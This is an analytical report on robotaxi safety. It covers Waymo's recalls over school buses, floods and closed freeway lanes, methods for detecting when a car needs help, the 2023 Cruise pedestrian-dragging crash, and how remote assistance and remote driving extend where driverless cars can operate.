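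The car had apparently treated the officer's instruction as cancelled once a lorry blocked its view of the officer. Most drivers would assume that the instruction still applied.

Waymo finished installing an update for this on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That is too recent to tell whether the fix has held. On the same day, the car on Interstate 280 also failed to follow police control of traffic when it tried to get past a traffic break, though the officers were using moving vehicles rather than hand signals.

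### Whether the cars asked for help

The recall reports on school buses, floods and the spring construction zones do not state whether any of the cars contacted a remote assistant. Only the construction-zone report mentions remote assistance. In it, Waymo told NHTSA that part of the remedy was enabling "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that has already entered such a zone. Waymo did not explain what the capability was, and the autumn incursions still happened.

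The causes that Waymo describes suggest that, in many cases, nothing would have prompted the car to request human help. If the software wrongly concludes that the car is blocking a bus, it chooses an action on that basis. The same applies if it misses an officer and treats the junction as empty, or fails to recognise a construction zone. The flooded road is less clear, since the software had flagged the water as a possible problem and might have been designed to stop and request help.

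If most of these cars did not request help, their failures are poor evidence that remote assistants make up for gaps in the software, because extra staff would not have helped a car that did not detect that it needed help.

### Familiar situations in unfamiliar variants

Every developer of driverless cars knows about school buses, road works, floods and traffic police. Under ISO 21448, these are known hazards (Area 2) rather than unknown ones (Area 3). Waymo failed to anticipate a particular version of each, such as an officer who disappears behind a passing vehicle.

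Two of the problems came from rules that make sense separately but can conflict. A car should keep out of the way of a bus, but it should stay still while a school bus is loading children. On a freeway it should avoid hazards in its own lane, but not by driving between cones into a lane where people are working. Listing "school bus" and "construction zone" as situations to test would not have revealed which rule the software would put first. These failures resemble Koopman's new combinations of familiar objects, except that these combinations included the software's own rules.

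This weakens the popular version of the argument, that cars fail because they keep meeting situations nobody has thought of. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters every week, according to Education Week (2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, and the number was similar the previous autumn, the cars had at least about 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks that produced the 12 citations, or fewer than one citation per thousand encounters. The cars rarely failed, but they failed in a common situation, and meeting more school buses did not by itself prevent the problem.

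The school-bus recall shows that the list of uncovered situations can grow, although in the probability model behind the argument it can only shrink. Waymo found that this behaviour appeared only with the new release, even though earlier releases already had the features for keeping out of the way of buses. An update meant to improve one part of the system had created a failure in another. Developers therefore have to keep checking things that used to work, however many miles the cars have driven.

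In another respect, the record supports the argument that developers close the gaps too slowly ever to finish. Waymo has a large fleet, skilled engineers and strong reasons to fix these problems quickly, yet its cars kept entering closed lanes after two rounds of changes that spring. This is roughly what one would expect if even a familiar category such as "lane closure" had a heavy tail, with many different layouts of cones, signs and lorries, each of which appears only occasionally.

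A less pessimistic explanation is that the freeway service was immature, as it was only a year old when California stopped it. Early software often has faults that take several attempts to fix, and a few more rounds of work might remove nearly all of these. In that case, the share of closures that cars mishandle should soon fall steeply, whereas if lane closures have a heavy tail, it should fall slowly because each fix deals with only a few layouts.

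Waymo could probably test this by counting both the closures its cars have passed correctly and the ones they entered. Only the number entered is public, which makes it hard to choose between the explanations.

The recalls are also a biased sample, because violations of familiar rules are easier to detect. Some school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, police notice vehicles that ignore them, and passengers remember being driven through a construction site. If a car misjudged something strange once on an empty street, the mistake might never appear in a recall. So we can't infer much about how many unknown unknowns Waymo's cars meet from the lack of obvious ones in its filings.

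### How the crash record fits with these failures

By November 2026 Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury. That June it had put the reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse at 92%. The figures cover miles driven with no safety driver on board and compare the cars' crash rate with a benchmark rate for human drivers. A 95% reduction means Waymo's cars had one serious crash over a distance in which the benchmark drivers would have had twenty.

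The result depends heavily on the benchmark. A fair one has to reflect the kinds of road the cars use and allow for minor crashes that human drivers never report. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, so that adjustment matters less for them. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars run, and it keeps them away from some of the conditions they handle badly. The comparison can therefore show that the service is safer than human driving within those limits, but not that the software would be safer everywhere.

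The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* provides a partial outside check. The newspaper analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. This fits the earlier point that a growing fleet can have more incidents while each trip becomes safer. The falling rate doesn't confirm the 95% figure, because it doesn't compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

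Self-driving cars can have a very good crash rate and still fail repeatedly in particular situations, mainly because most of these failures did not end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled school-bus behaviour or from the closed-lane incidents that autumn, so those events do not count in its crash statistics, although a child or a road worker could have been in the way.

Waymo's closed-lane incidents were few relative to the size of its service. It provides over half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Eleven incidents in that time are about one for every 260,000 trips. But most of those trips probably never went near a closed freeway lane, so the cars could have mishandled a large share of the closures they met and the rate over all trips would still be low.

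Human drivers make some of the same mistakes. In the NTSB's Austin case, five other drivers also passed the bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the company's report to NHTSA gives no figures. Waymo's cars may therefore have already been better than the average driver around school buses, even while they were breaking the law.

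California's regulator issued its freeway order because the cars had repeatedly entered places where construction crews were working. It did not claim that the cars crashed more often than human drivers.

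## How does a car recognise that it needs help, and what does it do until help comes?

Koopman believes many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed help, and several of the failures behind Waymo's recalls seem to fit that pattern. His example is freshly poured concrete, which cars from two robotaxi companies failed to avoid because the markings around it were too unlike the training data.

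### Confident and wrong

An object-recognition network usually scores each of its categories, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the categories are pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and sign. Given a person in a yellow raincoat, the network has to divide the 100% among those four, and if yellow things in the training data were mostly signs, it may put 98% on "sign". Training raises the percentages for correct answers on the training examples, but does nothing to lower them for inputs unlike any of those examples. A high percentage means that the input resembles one category much more than the others, which can be true of something that never appeared in the training data.

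Developers therefore add monitors that do not rely on the network's own confidence. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the context, the flow of data, the model itself and its outputs, because no single check covers everything.

### Ways of detecting trouble

One method is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and compare their answers. The networks give similar answers in familiar scenes, where the training data constrains them, but extrapolate differently in unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their answers can serve as a measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that takes less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

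But networks trained on the same data can have the same gaps and give the same wrong answer. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulated car in which disagreement rose before a collision, but which failed to predict some other dangerous situations, possibly because its training included too few and too one-sided examples of them. The level of disagreement also doesn't distinguish gaps in the training from scenes that are inherently unpredictable, such as a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb. A remote assistant may be able to make up for a gap in the training, but can't predict the pedestrian's choice much better than the car can.

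Another approach measures how far a scene lies from the training data. The car's neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise its content. Developers record the features of the training scenes and fit a statistical model of where they cluster. The car then flags any new scene whose features fall far outside the clusters. This method can miss an unusual scene if the network discards the detail that makes it unusual. For example, a stop sign on a post and one in a road worker's hand might have almost the same features. The method also flags scenes that are new but harmless.

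Conformal prediction comes closer to a guarantee. The developers take, say, 999 scenes that they did not use for training and measure the prediction error in each. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th. On the road, the car draws a margin of that size around each prediction, and the true value will fall inside the margin at least 99% of the time. For a traffic light, the method gives a set of possible colours instead of a margin. If the set contains both red and green, the car should request help.

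The guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same source as the 999 scenes, so it does not cover unfamiliar ones. It is also an average over all scenes. If construction zones make up 0.5% of them, the car could get every construction zone wrong and still meet the 99% target.

Cars can also compare sources that should agree, such as a camera with a laser scanner, the live scene with a stored map, or the movement the software commanded with what the wheels did. But an out-of-date map causes false alarms, and heavy rain can blind two sensors at once. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) applies the idea to newer driving models that write out their reasoning before they produce a path. Its monitor checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre in the text. That could catch a model that describes stopping and then plans to drive on, but if a model has misread the scene, its text and path can match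 and both be wrong.

The simplest triggers are probably the most dependable, because they don't rely on the network to detect its own uncertainty. A car can request help whenever it has stood still for some time without a red light or a queue ahead, has hit something, or meets an item on a list, such as a stopped school bus. However, the standstill trigger works only after the car has stopped, so it would not have helped the Waymo cars that drove between the cones, and the list covers only situations that somebody anticipated.

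*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines several of these checks. One monitor on the car tests whether the system is behaving correctly and safely, and another checks for unfamiliar scenes. Both connect to a control centre, where an operator can change the car's driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it.

### How well the detectors work

Evidence from simulation suggests that a driving system's uncertainty can help predict when it will fail. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty in about 113,000 driving episodes, then sorted them by uncertainty into ten equal groups. The share that ended in a collision, off the road or unfinished rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. A simple formula converted the uncertainty into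 failure probabilities that were off by 1.4 percentage points on average.

That makes it a useful ranking but a poor alarm by itself, because 85% of the episodes ended well even in the most uncertain group. The test maps were new to the software but apparently came from the same collection as the training maps, so we can learn little from the result about new kinds of situations.

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, worked with recorded driving, using a test set of 12,146 frames. Their planner scores thousands of candidate paths. To measure its indecision, they sample 100 of the paths, sort them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and add up the scores in each direction. Dividing by the total gives five shares, s₁ to s₅, and the uncertainty is their entropy:

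H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

H is zero if one direction has the entire score and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five are equal. Sima and colleagues flagged a frame when H exceeded 0.8, about half the maximum. This threshold caught 62.8% of the frames in which the planner failed outright, for instance by planning a path off the drivable area. It classified 73.6% of all frames correctly, whereas never flagging a frame would have been correct for about 84.4%. In 10,000 frames, those figures imply about 980 failures caught, 580 missed and 2,060 false alarms.

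Accuracy is a harsh measure here because it treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed failure. A more worrying result is that when the car responded to each flag by switching to a cautious standard path, its progress score fell from 86.5 to below 15, although its safety scores improved. The sizes of these changes are somewhat uncertain because the published figures are not quite consistent. A planner that scored zero on 15.6% of frames could not have averaged the reported 90.3 out of 100, and switching paths on about 30% of frames could not have cut the progress score below about 56.

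Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared different kinds of monitor on one existing planner. They used 5,119 recorded frames and counted a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's over three seconds, or hit a road user whom the human's path avoided. By that definition, the planner failed on 31.37% of frames. They measured how often each monitor gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 0.5.

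Distance from the training data was practically useless, scoring 0.500 when measured in the front camera's features and 0.526 in an overhead view of the scene. A small network trained to predict failures from the car's own motion, its route command and its planned path scored 0.900. Adding the planner's internal features did not measurably improve the result. Distance from the training data did better on a separate task, drawing a map of the lanes, scoring 0.729.

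These frames came from ordinary driving, and many of the "failures" were probably harmless differences of style. On a test closer to real danger, detecting when the planned path came within a metre of another road user, no monitor scored above about 0.71. The successful monitor also had to learn from examples of failure, which don't cover every case, so it may recognise kinds of mistake the planner has made before but miss new ones.

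### When a request is worth its cost

Suppose a monitor does give the car an estimate of its risk. Let p₀ be the chance of harm if the car carries on alone, p₁ the chance of harm if it gets help, L the loss if the harm occurs, and c the cost of the request, including the assistant's time and the delay. The expected loss is p₀L without help and p₁L + c with it. A request is therefore worthwhile when

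(p₀ − p₁)L > c

If the risk of a $1 million loss is 1 in 1,000 when the car acts alone (p₀) and 1 in 10,000 with help, help is worth $900, so a request that costs $5 is well worth making. But if an overconfident model sets p₀ at 1 in a million, the calculated value of help falls to minus $99, and the rule wrongly implies that a person would only increase the risk. Cheaper or faster assistants would not change that result, because the mistake is in p₀.

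Under this rule, a request is pointless when p₁ is about the same as p₀. If a child runs into the road, for example, no remote assistant can answer in time, so the car must brake by itself. Much of L may fall on people outside the company, such as road workers, while the company bears most of c. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore request help too rarely, even if its estimates of risk were perfect.

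### Why most requests are false alarms

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if real trouble is rare. Suppose that a car needs help in 1 of every 10,000 moments, and that its detector catches 99% of those moments but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million moments, the car needs help in 100. The detector catches 99 of them but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its requests for help are needed.

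A company can reduce the false alarms by making the detector less sensitive. The stricter setting below is invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| In a million moments | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real trouble caught | 99% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Useful requests | 99 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Missed | 1 | 20 |

The strict detector cuts requests by 89% but misses twenty times as many moments of real trouble. The saving shows up in the staff budget immediately, while the extra misses are much harder to notice because most will end without a crash and nobody will learn that the car should have requested help.

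Koopman warns that counting requests works against safety if managers then press for fewer of them. Managers have reason to do so, because requests cost money and delay passengers, too many at once can overload the staff, and the public treated Cruise's frequent use of human help as something of a scandal. A falling number of requests can mean that the software has improved or that the company has raised the threshold for asking for help, and outsiders can't tell which.

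Requiring two detectors to agree before the car requests help can soften the trade-off. If their errors are independent, the example gives 98 useful requests, about 100 false alarms and 2 misses. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever confuses one detector may well confuse the other. A company can also make false alarms less of a burden by letting the car cancel a request once the scene becomes clear, as Waymo does.

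### While the car waits

At 25 miles per hour a car covers about 110 metres in ten seconds, so it has to slow down or stop while it waits for help, unless the doubt concerns something well ahead. A Waymo car keeps re-evaluating the scene in the meantime, since a lorry blocking the lane may drive off. Waymo says the car sometimes stops even after an assistant has replied, if its software determines that stopping is safest. The car may then set off again by itself, or Waymo may have to send someone to drive it away.

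Stopping is a sensible default on a quiet street, where a stationary car is unlikely to hurt anyone, but elsewhere it can create a new danger. Drivers on a freeway do not expect a stationary car in a live lane. A car stopped in a junction is in the path of crossing traffic, and one stopped on a level crossing is in the path of trains, which need a long distance to brake.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. It blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved it by hand. In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency complained of repeated unplanned stops in travel lanes, which held up buses, light rail and streetcars. That same year, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of the city's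 North Beach district. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as designed, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

The collection has only eleven entries, one of them about a delivery robot, and several come from officials who were arguing for tighter rules. As Tandon and colleagues acknowledge, no central system exists for reporting such incidents, so nobody can say how often a stop causes harm. One complaint in the collection is that driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines, so it would also be wrong to conclude that cars should keep moving near an emergency.

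The cases do show that the car has to choose where to stop, and often has to do so early. A car that becomes unsure as it approaches a junction or railway crossing can wait before entering, but once it has entered, it may do better to continue slowly until it is clear. At a fire, the right place to stop depends on where the engines and hoses need to go, which the car may be unable to work out.

The nearest person who knows what the car should do may be a firefighter or police officer standing beside it. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, though only under controlled conditions. Smoke or a blocked view could make it much less reliable. Without such a system, emergency workers have to contact the company's remote staff or move the car themselves, when they have more urgent things to do.

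### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Designers trying to keep cars from blocking traffic can also go too far and make them move when they should stay put. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision. At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, one of its empty cars and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against the signal got past the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

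Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together what followed from two outside investigations that Cruise had paid for.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; immediate braking would still have avoided her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
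| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The car registers that its wheels are slipping and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It could have gone as far as 100 feet if the slipping wheels had not triggered a stop.

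According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software mistook the crash for a side collision. The car was meant to stay in place after some collisions, but this mistake led it to pull over instead. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian before the car hit her. Her legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them.

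The car did contact its remote assistants, but it stood still for only a twentieth of a second before acting on its own interpretation of the crash. Under the rule above, the wrong label made p₀ look small. But the car had braked because the object in front of it might be a person, so the possible loss was enormous, while waiting would have blocked a lane at night.

Koopman concludes that a brief wait for remote help is justified after a collision, despite public pressure to keep roads clear. In a shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he writes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. He suspects that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced the design. The cars in North Beach had blocked the streets less than two months before the dragging.

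We can't be sure that the assistants would have realised where she was. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation never established exactly what they saw. The report Cruise (2024) released refers to notes in which one assistant described seeing her thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. The investigators could not interview either assistant. About twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise still classed it as minor, based on what the remote team had reported.

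Waiting would have helped even if the assistants did not understand everything, because the car would have stayed still while they looked, and staying put was the right action. When emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote team to keep the car where it was so they could free her. She survived with severe injuries.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars. It told NHTSA that with the updated collision detection, the car would have stayed still in the October crash. The fix it described would classify collisions better but would not require a car to wait for a person before moving again.

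## What can a remote human do, and how does that widen where the car can operate?

Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the crash, but the car did not wait for them. In an ordinary request, the car stops or drives on cautiously while an assistant looks at the scene. The assistant's options then depend on the company's tools and on which instructions the car's software will accept.

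### One request from start to finish

A Waymo car may approach road works where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the software can't determine whether they close a lane or only shift it to one side. The car sends a request, and Waymo's system matches it with a free agent whom the company has trained and certified for that kind of request.

Waymo explained in 2024 that its remote agents see live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it. By comparing the two, an agent can notice, for instance, that the software has missed a cone. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps if the car has already passed a sign. Zoox also shows its tacticians the action the car is planning to take next.

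Waymo's cars and agents communicate mainly through questions and answers. Here the question is which lane the cones close. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the network delay and the time the agent needs to look and respond. The ADS keeps driving while it waits and may find the answer first.

Once a reply arrives, the ADS compares it with what the sensors show at that moment. In one case Waymo describes, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride through it. After the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, then rejoined the road when the agent proposed it.

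The agent then returns to a common pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car. If the advice doesn't get the car moving, Waymo can send roadside staff to drive it away. A separate, more experienced group, the Event Response Team, handles crashes and dealings with the police.

When several cars need help at once, Motional gives priority to crashes and scenes with emergency vehicles. It also considers whether the car has a passenger, how long it has been stuck and whether it has merely stopped in a traffic jam.

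### From a yes or no to a steering wheel

The tools differ in how much the person, rather than the ADS, decides. The table starts with those that leave the most to the ADS.

| What the person does | Example | What remains for the ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a fact | Waymo: is this a school bus with active signals? | What to do about it |
| Classifies an object | Marking a dark patch on the road as a shadow | Whether and how to drive over it |
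| Chooses a lane or route | Motional: make two lane changes to get around a blockage | When to change lanes, at what speed, and whether it is safe |
| Approves the car's plan | Motional, May Mobility | When to carry it out, and whether it is still safe |
| Draws or proposes a path | Motional, Waymo, Zoox | Speed, and stopping for anything in the way |
| Commands a short, slow move | Waymo's 2 mph tool; Tesla's forward or reverse "nudge" | Depends on the design |
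| Drives | Tesla, up to 10 mph | Enforcing limits on speed and acceleration |

Waymo's agents mostly work in the upper part of this table. Their simplest jobs include checking whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning. They can influence the car's route by marking a lane as closed or requesting a particular lane, and in the most complex cases they propose a path.

Motional's cars may send a proposed plan with a request for help. In a crowded pick-up area, for example, the agent can approve the plan or suggest moving to an outer lane instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. If a stationary vehicle blocks a car's way through a junction, the agent can draw a line around the vehicle on the screen. The car follows the line until it is past the obstacle, but stops if it detects something in the path.

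May Mobility describes a slightly different job, in which agents suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The agent may therefore be giving the car permission rather than information. For instance, a car might detect that it could pass a parked lorry by crossing a solid line, but still need someone to allow it. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay the agent's suggestion.

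Tesla gives its remote staff the widest range of controls. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems, unlock its doors, and change its destination or path. If none of that works, they may drive it themselves, but only once it has slowed to 2 miles per hour or less. The software checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting their commands.

Tesla's reason is that a car in a bad position may otherwise have to wait for an emergency worker or an employee to reach it. If a car is stuck on a level crossing, for example, driving it ten metres remotely might be far more useful than giving it more advice. Waymo's 2 mph tool addresses a narrower version of this problem by moving a stopped car onto the shoulder. At that speed the car covers about nine metres in ten seconds, which reduces the harm a mistaken command can do but leaves the car exposed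 to traffic for longer.

Most of the other companies rule out remote driving, which depends much more on the connection than remote assistance does. Motional argues that it would need a connection with no delay and constant high-quality coverage, neither of which exists. That overstates the requirement, since Phantom Auto's engineer drove a car through Las Vegas in 2018 while sitting in another state.

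Remote assistance is easier to add to an existing ADS than remote driving, according to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025). The person's input replaces part of what the car would have perceived for itself, and the rest of the software stays the same. This may be another reason robotaxi developers choose assistance, since most of them build their own remote systems.

The table ranks tools by how much control they give the remote human, but a tool that gives little control can still be dangerous. The assistant in Austin only answered a yes-or-no question, and the car then passed a school bus with its stop arms out. The ADS can compare a drawn path with the objects its sensors detect and reject the path if it would lead to a collision. A factual answer is harder to check because the car usually requests it when its own interpretation of the scene is uncertain.

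All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case as grounds for doubting this. The companies' letters don't say how often the software rejects advice. That figure would show whether the check has any effect, but it would be hard to interpret, since a high rate could mean cautious software or poor advice.

### How researchers have compared the tools

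A disengagement happens when an ADS stops driving because it has reached its limits, or when a person takes over from it. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest set of remote tools that could resolve many kinds of disengagements. Having fewer tools would make the system simpler to build, and identifying them would show which ones deserve more research.

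The study's scenarios and performance measures came from earlier publications, and experts at a workshop used them to compare the tools. The result was a combination of tools rather than a single best one. The study is useful as an organised collection of expert opinion from 2024, but the workshop did not test the tools on cars that were actually stuck.

Hans and Walter identify four kinds of remote assistance in this work. In perception modification, the person corrects the software's model of the surroundings, for example by marking a supposed obstacle as harmless. In collaborative path planning, the person and the software work out a path together. In waypoint guidance, the person places points on a map or image and the car plans its own path between them. In trajectory guidance, the person specifies the movement more completely, leaving the car less to plan.

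Later work has focused on making the more direct tools safer. Brettin and colleagues report that Brecht and Diermeyer developed a method in which the remote operator generates possible paths and the software calculates a risk for each. The risk depends mainly on other road users who might enter the path from the side. The system then picks a path and, if necessary, slows the car. This could help an operator who has overlooked a cyclist, but only if the car's own software has detected the cyclist and predicted roughly where the cyclist will go.

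Researchers have also moved from workshops to vehicles. In 2025 Krauss and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 comparison, published open-source software for both remote driving and remote assistance. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) tests remote driving in the field with full-size automated vehicles and gives the operator a bird's-eye view that combines data from several sensors.

### How help makes a larger service possible

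A remote assistant's answer about cones can widen the area where a company can run a usable service, though it doesn't enlarge the car's ODD, which depends on what the ADS is designed for. Even within its ODD, the ADS will meet scenes it can't resolve alone, and each can leave the car stopped in the road. If remote assistants resolve most of these cases, the company can also open service in districts where they happen often, such as a city centre full of road works and delivery lorries.

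An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Say the software meets a situation it can't resolve once every 500 miles and the average trip is 5 miles long. Without help, about 1% of trips would end with a stranded car. If remote assistants got 96% of those cars moving again, the figure would fall to 0.04%. For a trip of d miles, with m miles between unresolved situations and a share r that assistants resolve, the share of trips stranded is roughly

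(d / m) × (1 − r)

Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). At that volume, remote help in the example would reduce stranded trips from about 4,000 a week to 160. The table adds a harder district, where the software gets stuck five times as often.

| Miles between unresolved situations | Share resolved remotely | 5-mile trips stranded | Stranded per 400,000 trips |
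|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 1% | 4,000 |
| 500 | 96% | 0.04% | 160 |
| 100 | None | 5% | 20,000 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.2% | 800 |
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 4,000 |

With good remote help, a passenger in the harder district is less likely to be stranded than one in the easier district without it. Remote help can therefore widen where the cars operate. But the harder district also produces five times as many requests per mile, and its problems may be more difficult for people too. If assistants could resolve only 80% of those requests, the stranding rate would be back at 1%.

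Better software could achieve the same result, though probably not soon. To bring the rate down from 1% to 0.04% without remote help, the software would have to drive 12,500 miles between unresolved situations instead of 500. Under the square-root rule for heavy-tailed events, that 25-fold improvement would take 625 times the accumulated mileage. A company could hire and train remote assistants long before then. If the tail turned out to be short, the software would reach the same rate much sooner, and the advantage of remote help would be temporary.

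Counting only trips also leaves out the miles that cars drive empty. Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week at the time, but 400,000 trips of 5 miles come to only 2 million. In the example, the cars would get stuck 8,000 times a week, and in 320 of those cases they would stay stuck even with remote help. In half of those 320 cases, the car would be empty. It would inconvenience no passenger but could still block a bus or an ambulance.

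Nobody outside the companies can replace these invented numbers with real ones, because all seven refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Even the number of requests wouldn't be enough, because Waymo's cars resolve some of their requests themselves. The calculation requires the number of cases in which a car would have stayed stuck without help, and the share of those that people resolved correctly, since a wrong answer can also get a car moving.

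### When advice is enough and when someone has to drive

Hans and Walter ask which kind of remote help suits which part of the ODD. They apply a six-layer description of driving conditions from PEGASUS, a German research project, to a driverless truck that travels between depots, mostly on motorways.

| Layer | What remote assistance can add | What remote driving can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The road itself | Help with a local gap in the lane markings | Driving for miles without markings |
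| 2. Signs, traffic lights, toll and weigh stations | Interpretation once the truck has stopped; usually enough at toll and weigh stations | Taking over before the truck reaches a known trouble spot |
| 3. Temporary changes, such as road works and crash scenes | Guidance from a standstill | Driving through the whole scene |
| 4. Moving objects | Almost nothing | Little, except planned moves such as a lane change |
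| 5. Weather and light | New routes to avoid bad weather | A driver's judgement about hidden markings or snow-covered lights |
| 6. Network coverage | Works with short delays and interruptions | Needs a fast, stable connection |

The main difference, Hans and Walter argue, is that assistance at best brings the ADS back to its normal performance, whereas a remote driver temporarily adds to what the vehicle can do. An assistant can tell the truck which of two lanes is open. But if the next five miles have no lane markings and the ADS can't drive without them, advice will not get the truck through, though a remote driver might.

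Hans and Walter reached these conclusions by reasoning, without measuring how either system performs. Hans works for Vay, a German company that sells remote driving, which is a reason for some caution. Their strongest criticism of remote assistance is that the vehicle must stop before it can get help, which interrupts traffic. That matches Motional's description, in which most requests come from cars that are stationary or moving very slowly. It seems too strong for Waymo, whose cars can send a question while driving and may get an answer before they need to stop.

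Remote driving's dependence on the network limits where it can be used. A stopped car can usually wait out a short interruption, but a remotely driven one needs a constant connection. Hans and Walter warn that patchy coverage can split the area open to remote driving into "ODD-Islands". In a well-covered city, remote driving could therefore handle more kinds of scene than remote assistance, but on an isolated motorway it could handle fewer. Hans and Walter suggest that a vehicle could use both automated and remote driving, with the ADS covering the stretches where the connection is weak.

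### Why the car must be able to stop without help

Brettin and colleagues argue that there are limits to how far remote driving can extend the ODD, even though it can take a car through places its software can't handle. In their example, a car reaches a construction site outside its ODD and a remote operator guides it through. Halfway along, the connection fails, leaving the car with only an onboard system that wasn't designed for construction sites.

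The car might stop safely, hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Several members of the group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that simply brakes in a straight line on a city street when it loses its connection. They judged that fallback unsafe, given their assumptions about following traffic.

One proposal is to define a separate operational design domain (ODD) for teleoperation. A person could remotely assist or drive the vehicle only where it can reach an acceptable minimal risk condition without the connection. A dedicated on-board system could handle this, with the sole function of stopping the car in a sensible place.

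One advantage of this rule is that a company doesn't have to prove that a mobile network will never fail, which it almost certainly couldn't do. But the dedicated system would have to work in the scenes that the designers excluded from the ODD as too difficult. Brettin and colleagues concede that this system might face the same endless variety of situations as the ADS. The proposal sets a condition that such a system must meet but doesn't show how to build one.

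They also argue that remote help inside the ODD is questionable, because the ADS should be able to drive there unaided. That takes the definition of an ODD too literally, since a system can fail in conditions it was designed for. Waymo designed its cars to operate on streets with school buses, but the cars still sometimes made mistakes around them.

Their rule works well without that argument, since stopping is usually easier than continuing. A car that can't tell which lane the cones close can still detect the cones and stop in front of them. Remote help can extend a service in situations like this, where the ADS can stop safely but can't finish the trip. There may be many such situations on quiet streets. There are far fewer on freeways because stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous, so closed freeway lanes are among the harder places to rely on remote assistance.

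### What remote help cannot extend

No remote assistant can help with a danger that develops within a second or two. Waymo states in its letter that requests to its agents are not meant for real-time collision avoidance. Hans and Walter similarly conclude that the ADS has to handle moving objects almost entirely alone. So a company can't rely on remote staff to make up for weak pedestrian detection when it expands to roads where people often step out between parked cars.

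Remote help also depends on a network connection. If the connection fails, the companies' cars are supposed to find a suitable place to stop on their own, and Aurora applies the same rule to a truck whose request goes unanswered. This limits the danger, but a car that stops in a dead zone can't get advice. On a route without coverage, the software must be able to finish the trip, or someone has to be close enough to fetch the car.

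Bad weather can leave both the car and its remote assistant unable to see the road clearly, because the assistant relies on the car's sensors. When mud or snow blurs a camera's image, a person may interpret it better than the software does, for instance by guessing where the lane runs, but can't recover anything the camera didn't record.

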